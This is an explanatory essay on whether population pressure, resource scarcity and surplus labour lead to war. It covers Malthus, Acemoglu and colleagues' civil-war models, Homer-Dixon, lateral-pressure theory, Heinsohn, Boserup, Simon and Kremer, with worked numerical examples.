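# Population Pressure, Surplus Labour and War: The Arguments and the Historical Evidence

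## What population pressure, resource scarcity and surplus labour mean

Population pressure means more people relative to the land, water and other resources they depend on, at a given level of technology. For more than two centuries writers have argued that it makes people poor and leads to war. The best-known statement of this argument is *An Essay on the Principle of Population* by the English clergyman and economist Thomas Robert Malthus, published in 1798 and greatly expanded in 1803. Economists and political scientists still disagree about most steps in the argument.

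The claim that population growth causes war combines at least three claims. The first is that more workers on the same land earn lower wages, and some find no useful work. The second is that people with poor wages or no job lose little by taking up arms. The third, which does not depend on wages, is that groups and governments fight over land, water or food because there is too little to go round. Any of these can be true while the others are false. For example, a country may have many idle young men and stay at peace for decades, while two governments may quarrel over a river that runs through nearly empty country.

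Resource scarcity is a shortage relative to demand. It is a broader idea than population pressure because it can result from more users, a drought that cuts supply, or a landlord who fences off the only well.

### Malthus's argument

Malthus wrote against William Godwin and the Marquis de Condorcet, two philosophers who expected society to improve without limit. He argued that population, if nothing holds it back, grows geometrically, multiplying by the same factor in each period, while food grows at best arithmetically, by the same amount in each period. His evidence for the growth of population came from the northern states of America, where land was plentiful, people married young, and numbers had doubled every twenty-five years. Malthus's *Parallel Chapters from the First and Second Editions*, an 1894 reprint, sets the two versions of his argument side by side.

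The 1803 text applies this to Britain, starting with 11 million people and just enough food for them. After 25 years there would be 22 million people and enough food for all of them. After 50 years there would be 44 million people and food for 33 million. After a century there would be 176 million people and food for 55 million, leaving 121 million without any.

Critics have often attacked the arithmetical ratio as arbitrary, and it is, but Malthus meant it as a concession. The ratio assumes that the harvest grows by a constant amount, whereas he thought the yearly additions would shrink once farmers had taken up all the fertile land.

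A population cannot for long exceed what its food supply can support, so something must hold it down. Malthus called anything that lowers births a preventive check, chiefly marrying late or not at all. He called anything that shortens life a positive check, including unhealthy work, bad nursing of children, epidemics, famine and war. The term "check" describes war's effect on population. Malthus said much less often that population growth causes war. He came closest in a passage on "savage life", where he wrote that wars become more likely and more deadly as population approaches the limit of the food supply.

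For settled countries, Malthus described a slower cycle that works through wages and does not require war. Population grows before the food supply does, so food that once supported eleven million people must feed eleven and a half million. There are more labourers than jobs, so wages fall, while food prices rise. Poor couples put off marriage and population stops growing. Meanwhile, cheap labour encourages farmers to cultivate more land until the food supply catches up and the cycle starts again.

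The 1798 edition had traced every check on population growth to misery or vice, which left little hope for the poor. In 1803 Malthus added a check that was neither. He called it moral restraint, by which he meant putting off marriage until one can support a family and staying chaste in the meantime. If labourers generally did this, he argued, fewer workers would compete for jobs and wages would rise. The change matters for the argument about war because it means people can avoid the worst outcomes. Malthus now counted wars among the evils that people bring upon themselves, rather than those that "the laws of nature" impose.

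Malthus also argued that population pressure depends on the proportion of people to food, not on crowding. In an appendix of 1807 he compared a country to a pasture farm, which may carry fifty cattle or five hundred depending on the land. He thought that thinly peopled countries had too many people for their food supply more often than populous ones did. Population density alone is therefore a poor measure of population pressure.

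### Diminishing returns and the Malthusian trap

The economic core of the argument is the law of diminishing returns: if land stays fixed, each extra worker adds less to output than the one before. A small example makes the sizes clear. Let output be

Y = A × √(Z × N)

where Z is the amount of land, N the number of workers and A the level of technology. Fix land at 100 units and start with A = 1. With competitive employers the wage equals what the last worker adds to output, which here is half of output per head. Whatever workers do not receive goes to the owners of land as rent.

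| Workers | Technology | Output | Output per head | Wage | Rent per unit of land |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 400 | 1 | 200 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 400 | 2 | 400 | 1 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

When the workforce quadruples, output only doubles. Output per head and the wage both fall by half, while each unit of land earns twice as much. A unit of land that initially earned as much as one worker now earns as much as four.

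Acemoglu, Fergusson and Johnson (2017), in *Population and Civil War*, base their account of conflict on a general version of this model. A person's income is a wage plus a share of land rent, and as population grows, the share of land matters more to what that person can consume. Seizing land therefore becomes more attractive where armed men can do so. They stress that the mechanism "says nothing about increases in population per se". It concerns population that grows faster than technology, and the last row of the table shows why: when technology doubles output, output per head and the wage return to their original levels. A unit of land still earns four times the wage, however, so in this particular formula better technology relieves the poverty without reducing the value of land relative to wages.

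The same figures also illustrate the Malthusian trap. In this example, 100 workers each produce 1 at first, and births equal deaths at that income. An invention then doubles output, so each worker produces 2. Couples marry earlier and fewer children die, so the population grows until output per head is back at 1, which happens when there are 400 workers. The population is now four times as large, but the average person is no better off.

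Sharp, Strulik and Weisdorf (2010), in *The Determinants of Subsistence Income in a Malthusian World*, define "subsistence income" as the income at which population holds steady. They warn that the phrase is commonly misread, since this income can be well above the level of hunger. In the mid-seventeenth century, when England's population was constant, the wages of the poorest farm labourers could buy far more than the roughly 1,500 calories a day that a body needs.

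In the Malthusian model, better farming increases the population but has no lasting effect on income. A higher death rate raises income because each survivor has more land, so war can raise income per head. This fits English records from 1541 to 1700, in which Sharp and colleagues found that a 1 per cent higher death rate went with real wages about 0.4 per cent higher in the long run. They found no such relation for 1700 to 1830, which suggests that the Malthusian trap was already weakening.

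The demographic transition, the shift from high death and birth rates to low ones, finally ended the trap in most countries. Death rates usually fall first, as medicine, sanitation and food supply improve. Birth rates follow decades later, and meanwhile the population grows very fast. Parents who are richer, better schooled and surer that their children will survive choose to have fewer of them, the opposite of what the trap requires. Without migration, population stops growing once women have about 2.1 children each, and most current projections show the world total levelling off before 2100. Countries in the middle of the transition have the fastest growth and many young people, so most modern arguments about population and war concern them.

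### Surplus labour

Low wages and surplus labour are different things, though writers on population often treat them as the same. Surplus labour consists of workers who could leave their present work with little or no loss of output, or who want work at the going wage and cannot find it. The worked example has no surplus labour, because everyone has a job and even with 400 workers on the land the last one still adds 0.25. Diminishing returns alone can produce low wages, but surplus labour arises only if something keeps the wage from falling to the level at which employers would hire everybody, or keeps people on a farm where they add next to nothing. A family can keep them there by sharing its food among all its members, whether or not it needs each one's work. The economist W. Arthur Lewis based a famous 1954 theory of development on such workers.

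Malthus described something close to surplus labour in his remarks on France and Ireland. He argued that small inherited plots in France and easily rented potato grounds in Ireland allowed couples to marry without waiting for a job, so the population outgrew the capital and employment available. Some people then had no work or income, and competition from them pushed down the pay of the rest. Malthus's explanation rests partly on how property was divided, which gives some support to those who blame institutions more than population size.

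Malthus granted in 1807 that Napoleon's France, then at war with Britain, could perhaps fill its ranks more easily because "poverty and want of employment are powerful aids to a recruiting serjeant". But he thought a fully employed country could always find soldiers if it offered them "adequate motives". Economists now describe the effect of poverty and unemployment on recruitment using the opportunity cost of fighting, which is the income a person gives up by taking up arms. In the worked example, that cost halves from 0.50 to 0.25 when the workforce quadruples. Governments and rebel leaders still need a reason to fight, however cheaply they can raise an army.

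### Civil war and war between states

A civil war, or intrastate conflict, is fought between a government and one or more organised groups inside its borders. A war between states, or interstate conflict, has a government on each side. Cheap recruits may matter a great deal to a rebel leader who must pay volunteers, but much less to a government that can conscript, so evidence about one kind of war does not carry over to the other.

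The standard modern data come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) in Sweden, which works with the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). The *UCDP/PRIO Armed Conflict Dataset Codebook* (Pettersson 2026) sets the threshold for an armed conflict at 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year, with a government on at least one side, and the threshold for a war at 1,000. Correlates of War, an older American project with lists going back to 1816, also uses a threshold of 1,000 battle-related deaths and leaves out smaller conflicts.

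These lines are partly arbitrary. Thirty deaths between June and September count as a year of conflict in the Uppsala data, but the same number spread from November to February may not count in either year. The totals also depend on definitions. For 2025, Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) reported 65 conflicts that involved a state, of which 13 were wars, and eight conflicts between states, the most since its records began in 1946. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, counted six between states in the same year. Conflicts between states are few but can kill very large numbers of people. By Uppsala's count, the war between Russia and Ukraine accounted for about 62 per cent of the world's battle deaths in 2025.

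The Uppsala coders record whether the parties to a conflict say they are fighting over territory, government or both. Pettersson warns that the stated issue does not reveal why they fight, and the coders have no category for hunger or overcrowding. Researchers who want to know whether population pressure contributed to a conflict therefore have to infer it from the history of the case or from statistics across many countries.

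### Why a correlation proves little

If countries with faster population growth had more wars, that would be weak evidence that growth causes war, because war also affects population and other factors can affect both. War kills people, drives others abroad and delays marriages and births. These effects reduce the population of countries at war, which could hide or understate a real effect of population on conflict. A weak government, for example, may fail to provide schools and clinics, which keeps birth rates high, and may also fail to deter rebels.

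If a conflict counts as a war once it passes a fixed threshold, such as 1,000 deaths, a growing country can be classified as at war without becoming more violent. At the same rate of violence per inhabitant, a country of 100 million people passes 1,000 deaths long before a country of one million does. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore also measured battle deaths per head of initial population and tried a threshold that varied with a country's size.

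To separate the effect of population from other causes of war, they mainly used an instrumental variable, an outside influence that changes population and can affect war only through that change. They used the disease campaigns of the 1940s and after. Penicillin, the insecticide DDT and new public health methods came from a handful of rich countries and spread across the world within a few years. A country where malaria and tuberculosis killed many people in 1940 could save far more lives than one where they killed few, and a war in the 1970s could not have caused that difference.

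The researchers used each country's 1940 death rates from fifteen diseases, and the dates of the worldwide campaigns against those diseases, to calculate how far deaths should have fallen regardless of what the country's own government did. They used that figure to predict population growth, then tested whether the predicted growth, which war could not have caused, was associated with more years of civil war.

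The population of the average country in the sample roughly doubled between 1940 and 1980. In the simple correlation, a rise of that size was associated with about 2.2 more years of civil war in the 1980s than in the 1940s. The instrumental-variable estimate was about 4.2 years. The simple correlation would be expected to give a lower figure if war holds population down, because that would mask part of the effect.

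The larger figure depends on the assumption that disease in 1940 was linked to later war only through population. Countries with heavy disease were also poorer, and many were colonies approaching independence, which itself led to wars. Acemoglu and colleagues tried to allow for this by letting conflict follow different trends according to a country's early income, its institutions and whether it was independent in 1940. They could not correct for the missing death records for most of sub-Saharan Africa, and only five of their 65 countries are African.

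## The case that population pressure leads to war

Even a sound estimate that population growth brings more civil war does not explain why people in a more crowded country would take up arms. Neo-Malthusian writers, who hold that population growth and resource depletion cause poverty and violence, have offered several explanations. Some study peasants and governments in poor countries, and others study the foreign policy of great powers. Hardly any claim that crowding leads directly to war. In the better versions of the argument, population growth must combine with another factor, such as unequal landholding, a weak government or a rival state with the same ambitions.

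### Scarcity in poor countries

The most influential modern version of this argument came from a three-year project in the early 1990s, in which thirty researchers from ten countries looked for links between scarcity and violence. The political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon, who led the project, argued in *Environmental Scarcities and Violent Conflict* (1994) that shortages of cropland, fresh water, forests and fish were already contributing to violence in many developing countries and would contribute to more.

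Homer-Dixon traced such shortages to a shrinking supply, a growing population and unequal access. In a hypothetical village where all three occur, 50 families share 100 hectares, or 2 hectares each. Erosion ruins 20 hectares, which leaves each family 1.6. The village then grows to 80 families, with 1 hectare each. Finally, five families take half of the remaining land, leaving the other 75 with about half a hectare each. Homer-Dixon used the term "environmental scarcity" for shortages from any of these causes, alone or combined.

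He thought these causes did most harm together, and he described two common patterns. In one, which he called resource capture, depletion and population growth encourage powerful groups to change the rules of access in their favour. His example was the Senegal River, which separates Senegal from Mauritania. After drought and the prospect of food shortages in the 1970s, governments in the region sought money for dams to irrigate the valley. The price of land along the river rose sharply. Mauritania's elite, mainly white Moors, then rewrote the land law so that black Africans lost the right to farm, herd and fish on the Mauritanian bank. In 1989 Mauritanians killed Senegalese farmers in the valley, and ethnic violence in both countries killed several hundred people. The Mauritanian government expelled some 70,000 of its black citizens and seized their property. Mauritania had only about two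 people per square kilometre at the time, so the pressure was on one strip of good land, not the whole country.

The other pattern, ecological marginalisation, begins with unequal access to land. Poor people who cannot get good land move to steep slopes, dry margins or forests, where farming soon damages the soil. In the Philippines a small elite owned most of the fertile lowlands, while the population grew by 2.5 to 3 per cent a year. Farms and factories did not create enough jobs for the extra workers. Millions moved to the cities, and millions more to the hills, where they burned the forest to clear fields and the soil washed away. During the 1970s and 1980s the communist New People's Army found many supporters among these upland farmers.

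As Homer-Dixon recognised, poverty alone does not produce a rebellion. He argued that scarcity also weakens the state, which has to pay for dams, fertiliser and food subsidies just as falling farm output reduces its revenue. Rebels then need an organisation and an opportunity to act. The Philippine insurgency lost strength after President Ferdinand Marcos fell, although conditions in the countryside had barely improved. Homer-Dixon attributed this partly to the greater legitimacy of the elected government that followed. The example supports his account of how rebellions start, but it also suggests that a change of government can weaken a rebellion while the pressure on land continues.

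Critics have objected to his definition of scarcity because it includes unequal access. A revolt against landlords can count as a conflict over scarcity even if the population has not grown and the soil has not deteriorated. Nils Petter Gleditsch, a Norwegian peace researcher, complained that much of this literature did not make clear whether absolute shortage or environmental damage was the cause. A Wilson Center commentary (2000) defended the broad definition. But that definition is a problem for the narrower claim that population growth causes war, because evidence about unequal landholding does not show the effect of population growth.

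Homer-Dixon argued against those who regard scarcity as a mere symptom of bad politics. In the Senegal valley, he said, scarcity itself changed the politics by giving the elite a reason to rewrite the law. Some of the damage also depends on physical facts, such as how thin the soil is, and some is irreversible, so even a better government would have to live with it later. This reply is fair, but limited. His team chose cases in which a link between scarcity and violence already seemed likely, so the cases can show how scarcity leads to violence but not how often it does.

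### Lateral pressure

Homer-Dixon expected most of this violence to stay inside countries and found little sign that states fight each other over farmland or forests. Poor states that depend on such resources usually lack the means to attack a neighbour. The political scientists Nazli Choucri and Robert North had dealt with stronger states in a 1975 theory. They used the term "lateral pressure" for a society's tendency to extend its activities beyond its borders by trade, settlement, investment or conquest.

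In *Threats to sustainability*, Wils, Kamiya and Choucri (1998) express lateral pressure as a function of technology times population, divided by resources. Each person needs resources, and an advanced economy uses more resources per person and more kinds of them. If a population grows by half and its technology doubles while resources at home stay the same, the ratio triples.

In a chapter of *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Population and Conflict* (edited by Choucri, 1984), North described how population pressure may lead to war. As resources at home run short, their cost rises. A society can respond by acquiring territory, sending out emigrants, trading, developing new technology, or doing several of these at once. Its merchants, settlers and officials acquire interests abroad, some of which the government comes to see as worth defending. If another growing state is doing the same in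 the same region, their interests collide. Each government may read the other's defensive measures as threats and respond with more weapons, and a dispute they might once have settled can then become a war.

In this theory, the effects of population growth depend on a country's technology, resources and access to trade. North thought a populous country with little technology and few resources, such as nineteenth-century India or China, was more likely to be a victim than an aggressor. He thought a populous, technically advanced country that lacked resources and could not trade freely was the most likely to turn to conquest, and his model was Japan before the Second World War. Britain and France had the technology and the resources to build empires. Sweden, with few people for its level of technology, could get what it needed more cheaply by trade.

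Technology therefore affects civil and interstate war in opposite ways. In Malthusian accounts of civil war, better farming relieves pressure because the same land can feed more people. In Choucri and North's theory, technology adds to the pressure. Wils and colleagues reconcile the two by separating lateral pressure from "internal tension", which rises with population but falls with technology. They argue that technology makes people less dependent on their own land but increases the total resources they use. If so, industrialising may reduce conflict within a country while making that country more of a danger to others.

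The theory's weakness is that it is compatible with so many outcomes. A state under pressure may conquer a province or sign a trade treaty, and we cannot predict which from the ratio of people and technology to resources. North himself wrote that population growth is rarely, if ever, the immediate explanation of a war. Leaders may also use overpopulation as a pretext for war. The French demographer Alfred Sauvy, whose work Choucri summarises, distinguished such wars from those in which the shortage of living space was real.

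The original evidence is also flawed because Choucri and North tested the theory only on states that had fought in the First World War. Cranmer and Siverson (2007), in *Demography, Democracy and Disputes*, object that this left out countries such as Spain and Sweden, whose populations also changed but which took no part in the outbreak of the war. Without them, the test cannot show whether population pressure was greater in the countries that fought.

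### Surplus sons and unmarried men

The German sociologist Gunnar Heinsohn argued more bluntly in *Söhne und Weltmacht* ("Sons and World Power"), a 2003 bestseller, that sons fight over positions rather than food. If a father has four sons, one can inherit his farm, shop or standing, but the other three must find positions elsewhere. If society has too few respectable ones, they compete for them by force. In Heinsohn's view, better nutrition and schooling do not solve the problem and may even produce fitter and more ambitious competitors, so a country can become richer and more violent at the same time.

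*World Power Theory*, an article critical of Heinsohn, quotes his list of six outlets for surplus sons: violent crime, civil war, revolution, emigration, genocide, and conquest or colonisation. He also applied the idea to European empires. In *War Index des Islam*, he notes that Europe's population rose from about 50 million in 1485 to about 500 million in 1915, and argues that this steady supply of people helped Europeans to subdue most of the world. Among present-day cases, he pointed to countries such as Afghanistan and Pakistan. According to figures he gave in the Washington Examiner's *A Demographic Theory of War*, 25 million of their 38 million boys under 15 were second, third or fourth sons.

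Heinsohn saw a dangerous youth bulge wherever people aged 15 to 24 made up more than 20 per cent of the population. In *NATO's Demographer*, the sociologist Göran Therborn replies that Sweden had a youth bulge from the eighteenth century until the First World War, and that it explains nothing important in Swedish history. He also points out that Heinsohn ignores weapons. A small army with machine guns can defeat a much larger number of young men without them, as European armies did in Africa. Statistics are needed to test whether young men make wars more likely, but Therborn's objections show that we cannot predict who will fight or who will win from the number of sons alone.

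In their 2004 book *Bare Branches*, Valerie Hudson and Andrea den Boer made a related argument about men who cannot marry. Where parents abort female foetuses or neglect their daughters, as many have done in China and India, men come to outnumber women, and the poorest men are the most likely to stay single. Hudson and den Boer argued that such men are more prone to violence, particularly in groups, and that governments may become more authoritarian to control them, or may send them to fight elsewhere. This is not strictly an argument about population pressure, since men can outnumber women even in a country whose population is shrinking.

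### When seizing land pays

None of these writers specifies how much population growth would make fighting worthwhile. Acemoglu, Fergusson and Johnson do so with a short model in *Population and Conflict* (2020), the published version of their 2017 paper.

Imagine two groups of equal size, each owning some land. If they fight, everyone loses part of their wages, and the winner takes part of the loser's land. For a member of the group that is considering an attack, the expected gain is

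−ρ × w + [p × λ₂ × θ₂ − (1 − p) × λ₁ × θ₁] × R

Here w is the wage, ρ is the fraction of it that fighting costs, R is the total rent from all land, and p is the attackers' chance of winning. The attackers hold a share θ₁ of the land and their opponents a share θ₂, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the fractions of those shares that the other side could take. The term in square brackets is the share of all land that the attackers can expect to gain, net of what they can expect to lose.

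When the population grows and technology does not improve, w falls and R rises, as in the earlier table. If the term in brackets is positive, both changes make an attack more attractive. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that population growth makes the group closest to attacking more willing to attack.

Land and minerals are easy to seize and keep their value after a battle, whereas war would scatter the suppliers a factory depends on, and nobody can confiscate an engineer's training. In the model, population growth should therefore be most likely to lead to fighting over natural resources in farming countries, particularly those whose economies grow slowly. The researchers report evidence of both patterns. In the model, a weak group that owns a lot of land is also in more danger than one that owns little.

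### Why the two sides do not make a deal

War destroys output, so both groups would be better off if the owners paid the attackers to stay at home. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that such a deal fails because the owners cannot make a believable promise to keep paying.

Suppose that victory would bring a group land worth 1 a year for ever, and that its members value each year's income at 5 per cent less than the previous year's. The land is then worth 20 to them today. Its current owners might be able to pay 3 this year and promise the rest later. But suppose the group can rebel only now, perhaps because the army is busy elsewhere. Once that chance has gone, the owners have no reason to keep paying. The group knows this, so it attacks, although both sides would have preferred a lasting deal. If the group could rebel in any year, the continuing threat would make the owners keep their promise.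 In the model, war is therefore more likely where chances to rebel are rare and people care about the future.

This explanation relies on two strong assumptions. The first is that the owners can pay only in cash, not in land. An immediate land reform would transfer the lasting benefit without requiring trust. The second is that the result of a war is permanent, with no further conflict, which makes victory worth more than most real rebels could expect. Still, many landowners have refused land reform, and trust is a real problem wherever a government can rebuild its strength after making concessions.

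### A test with numbers

Acemoglu and colleagues give no numerical example. The calculation below is an added illustration, not theirs, and it uses the same 100 units of land as the earlier table. Everyone owns an equal share. Fighting costs each attacker 40 per cent of the wage. The attackers have a 60 per cent chance of doubling their land and a 40 per cent chance of losing it all, so on average they gain a fifth of a holding. The payoff per head is therefore

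−0.4 × wage + 0.2 × rent per head

The result depends on how well labour can replace land, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. When wages fall 10 per cent relative to rents, farmers use about 5 per cent more labour per unit of land if the elasticity is 0.5, and about 20 per cent more if it is 2. The table compares three formulas that give the same result with 100 workers.

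| Output | Elasticity | Workers | Wage | Rent per head | Payoff per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| √(Z × N) | 1 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| √(Z × N) | 1 | 400 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| 2ZN / (Z + N) | 0.5 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| 2ZN / (Z + N) | 0.5 | 400 | 0.08 | 0.32 | +0.032 |
| (√Z + √N)² / 4 | 2 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| (√Z + √N)² / 4 | 2 | 400 | 0.375 | 0.1875 | −0.1125 |

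With the first formula, the wage and the rent per head are always equal, so the cost of fighting is always twice the gain. The payoff rises from −0.10 to −0.05 only because everyone is poorer and has less to lose or win, and it stays negative at any population size. Where labour replaces land poorly, wages collapse while rent per head falls much less, so fighting breaks even at 200 workers and has a positive payoff at 400. Where labour replaces land easily, population growth makes fighting slightly less attractive.

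The paper's general result looks stronger because its calculation holds each person's share of the land fixed while the population grows. If the population grows from one hundred to four hundred, people can no longer each own a hundredth of the land. If an attacker's expected gain stayed at the same fraction of all land, the payoff under the first formula would rise from −0.10 to +0.10. A fixed share may be a suitable assumption for a ruling family or a small armed band whose membership does not grow with the population, which is close to what Homer-Dixon meant by resource capture. It is unsuitable for a mass movement of peasants, who would have to divide what they seized among many more people.

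The payoff also depends on what the fighting destroys. In the 2017 version of the model, Acemoglu and colleagues assumed that conflict destroys part of all output, including the rent on the attackers' own land. Under that assumption and with the same numbers, the attackers lose 0.34 with 100 workers and about 0.12 with 400, even in the formula where labour is a poor substitute for land.

For a mass movement, then, the Malthusian result requires land that is hard to replace. *Land and Infinite Debt Rollover* (2025) shows that when the elasticity of substitution is above 1, land's share of output shrinks towards zero as labour grows. *Unbalanced Growth and Land Overvaluation* (2023) collects estimates above 1, including 1.16 for homes and 1.39 for commercial buildings in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and about 1.25 for Chicago and Berlin. But these figures describe cities, where a builder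 short of land can add another storey. A farmer has to get more from the same field by weeding, terracing, irrigating or planting a second crop, and how much this work can add varies by place.

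## The case that scarcity brings invention and trade

The optimists also start from how much more a farmer can get from the same field. They accept that more people put pressure on land and other resources, but they expect this pressure to make people farm more intensively, look for substitutes, invent and trade until the shortage eases without a war.

### Boserup's sequence of farming systems

Malthus asked how many people a given way of farming could feed. In *The Conditions of Agricultural Growth* (1965), the Danish economist Ester Boserup argued instead that farming communities change their own methods, but seldom until population growth forces them to.

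Boserup classified farming systems by how often farmers crop a field before leaving it fallow. The table lists her five systems. The last two columns are an added illustration for a family of five that sows 2 hectares a year and always gets the same yield. The family rests its land for 22 years under forest fallow, 8 years under bush fallow and 1 year under short fallow. In the first two systems, it crops each plot for two years before moving on.

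| System | Rest between periods of cropping | Hectares needed per family | People per square kilometre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest fallow | 20 to 25 years | 24 | 21 |
| Bush fallow | 6 to 10 years | 10 | 50 |
| Short fallow | 1 or 2 years | 4 | 125 |
| Annual cropping | a few months | 2 | 250 |
| Multi-cropping (two crops a year) | little or none | 1 | 500 |

The last system feeds over twenty times as many people as the first, but requires more work. Under forest fallow, farmers burn the trees and plant in the ash, where few weeds grow. When fallows shorten, grass replaces the trees, and farmers need a plough and animals to pull it. Annual cropping exhausts most soils unless farmers add manure, and a second crop often needs irrigation. Food per hectare rises while food per hour of work falls, so people who know about the plough may sensibly choose not to use it while they still have forest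 to burn.

Boserup expected institutions to change too. Families who crop the same field every year want a lasting right to it, and a denser population makes roads and markets cheaper per person. Her followers often cite Machakos, a dry, hilly district of Kenya. Its population grew more than fivefold between the early 1930s and 1990, yet farmers terraced the slopes and output per head rose. But the farmers were also close to Nairobi, and many crowded districts have no growing market nearby.

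Boserup's argument is less optimistic than its reputation suggests. In it, people stay fed and employed, but if each hour of work earns less, the opportunity cost of fighting may still fall. Farmers also need time, land that yields more with extra work, and confidence that nobody will take the terraces they build. In the Philippine hills Homer-Dixon described, more intensive use caused the soil to wash away.

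### Simon on prices and substitutes

In a market economy, people notice scarcity in prices rather than in their own fields, as Boserup's villagers do. The American economist Julian Simon built *The Ultimate Resource* (1981, revised in 1996) around this idea. When more people with higher incomes want a resource, its price rises. The higher price gives users a reason to waste less, firms a reason to look for new supplies, and inventors a reason to look for substitutes. Many of those who search fail at their own expense, but eventually some succeed.

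Suppose copper costs 100 a tonne and growing demand pushes the price towards 150. At 120, reopening a mine with poorer ore becomes profitable, and at 140, builders switch to plastic pipes. These responses slow the rise but might still leave copper more expensive than before. Simon, however, argued that the price usually ends up below where it started, because people keep what they learned while looking for new supplies and substitutes, and others can use that knowledge too. On this view, a shortage leaves people better off than if it had never happened.

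Ordinary economics explains why high prices bring some relief, but it does not guarantee that last step. Simon relied on the historical record, which showed that raw materials and food had become cheaper over the long run, and he won a bet on metal prices against the biologist Paul Ehrlich. He thought price was the right measure of scarcity because people want what a resource does for them, such as carrying a current, rather than the resource itself. By that measure, he said, human labour had become scarcer, since wages had risen around the world while the population grew.

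Prices are a poor guide when nobody owns the resource. A fisherman who overfishes an open sea pays nothing for the damage. Cheap grain on the world market is also little help to a landless family with no wages to buy it.

Simon admitted that extra people are a burden at first, and he thought his mechanism worked best where people had economic liberty and secure property. He pointed to North and South Korea, East and West Germany, and China and Taiwan. Each pair began with similar cultures and rates of population growth but had different political systems, and the economies with less state control did far better. He concluded that the political system fully explained the differences in these cases. That counts against Malthus, but it also means these cases don't show that population growth caused the successes.

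### Kremer's model of population and ideas

Simon also argued that a larger population contains more potential inventors. Kremer (1993) turned this into a model in *Population Growth and Technological Change* and tested it on a million years of population estimates. The model depends on the fact that any number of people can use an idea without using it up, so inventing a better plough costs the same whether a thousand farmers adopt it or a million.

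In the notation of the earlier worked example, Kremer's output formula is

Y = A × N^α × Z^(1−α)

where α is a number between 0 and 1. The earlier example used one half. Kremer began with the Malthusian trap, so with land fixed, population grows at the rate of technology divided by (1 − α). If α is two-thirds, a 1 per cent improvement in technology eventually supports about 3 per cent more people.

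He then assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are. Technology therefore grows at the rate g × N, where g measures inventiveness per person. Putting the two together gives the central equation:

growth rate of population = g × N / (1 − α)

If invention depends on population, a population's growth rate should double when its size doubles. Otherwise, the growth rate would be unrelated to size.

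Kremer's early figures come from archaeology and his later ones from censuses and the United Nations. In his basic estimate, annual growth was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each extra billion people. The last column below applies that figure to his data.

| Year | Population (millions) | Growth until the next estimate (% a year) | Growth implied by Kremer's estimate (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
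| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045 | 0.002 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8 | 2.3 |

The fit is good until the last row, but such growth cannot continue. In 1960 three engineers extended a similar curve and concluded, presumably as a joke, that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. In the fuller version of Kremer's model, population takes time to catch up with technology, so incomes rise as invention speeds up, which eventually causes the demographic transition. With more than 8 billion people, the simple equation would now give growth of over 4 per cent a year, but the actual rate is below 1 per cent.

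For a second test, Kremer compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another after the last ice age. If larger populations invent more, the largest regions should have had the most advanced technology by 1500, and they did. The Old World ranked first, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. Flinders Island, the smallest at about 680 square kilometres, ranked last, as its inhabitants had died out some 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. The probability of five regions falling in this order by chance is 1 in 120. However, five cases are few, and the Old World also had more plants and animals suitable for farming.

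Kremer's evidence fits Simon's argument better than Boserup's. Kremer argued that if hardship were the main spur to invention, rising incomes should have slowed it, but incomes and the pace of invention rose together.

Kremer's model, however, explains little about any one country in any one decade. Belgium is rich because it can use other people's inventions, so its wealth doesn't depend on having many inventors. Kremer wrote that institutions may matter more than population over short periods, and he left exhaustible resources out of the model. For most of the million years he studied, invention increased the population but hardly raised living standards. His model is therefore compatible with a Malthusian century in a particular country.

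### Why conquest may stop paying

In *Lebensraum* (1989), Simon applied his theory to war. He accepted that talk of overcrowding had often helped cause international conflicts. He also accepted that a war for land may sometimes have made economic sense before modern times, but he thought it no longer did. He argued that population growth prompts discoveries that make land and resources easier to obtain, so in the long run it may weaken one of the motives for war.

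A hypothetical example shows why buying grain is usually cheaper than conquering land to grow it. A country is short of a million tonnes of grain a year, which would cost 250 million dollars at 250 dollars a tonne. Its generals propose to seize a neighbour's wheat fields in a war that would cost 10 billion dollars. At 5 per cent interest, borrowing that sum would cost 500 million dollars a year, twice the grain bill. The conqueror would still have to pay for seed, labour and machinery, so if land rent is 30 per cent of the grain's price, it would save only 75 million dollars a year.

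In a modern economy, land rent is a small part of income, and most wealth depends on skills, firms and trading links, which are hard for invaders and rebels alike to seize. But conquest can still bring in money, as it did when Germany extracted large payments from occupied France during the Second World War. Leaders may also fight when it does not pay. In 1910 the English writer Norman Angell argued that conquest brought industrial nations no profit, and the First World War began four years later.

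The argument also requires a willing seller. A government that fears a blockade may prefer to own an oilfield even if oil is cheaper to buy, which is why access to trade is so important in Choucri and North's theory. The argument is weaker still for civil wars in farming countries, where poor rebels cannot afford to buy land or minerals.

In a model by the economist Lagerloef, technology makes war less likely by easing competition for resources, but it also makes the wars that do occur deadlier, which the optimists tend to overlook.

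### The ingenuity gap

Neo-Malthusians can accept that scarcity can lead to invention. Homer-Dixon (1995), in *The Ingenuity Gap*, agreed that scarcity raises prices and that higher prices encourage new ideas, but argued that some poor societies cannot produce or apply enough of them.

He used "ingenuity" to mean ideas applied to practical problems. It can be technical, such as a drought-resistant seed, or social, such as a workable system of farm credit or a bargain between rival users of a river. He thought technical ingenuity depends on social ingenuity. A society has an "ingenuity gap" when it supplies less of either than it needs to stay as well off as it was before the scarcity.

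The need for ingenuity grows as shortages combine. A society that loses its forest needs more than a new source of wood, because the loss may also bring erosion, irregular rivers and reservoirs full of silt. On the supply side, Homer-Dixon named four obstacles:

- Markets may misprice resources, and inventors may earn too little from ideas that others can copy.
- Small, powerful groups may block reforms that threaten their interests. He called this social friction.
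- Poor countries lack capital and trained people. In 1980 sub-Saharan Africa had about 45 research scientists and engineers per million people, against 2,900 in developed countries.
- Science is slow and expensive, and political turmoil easily disrupts it.

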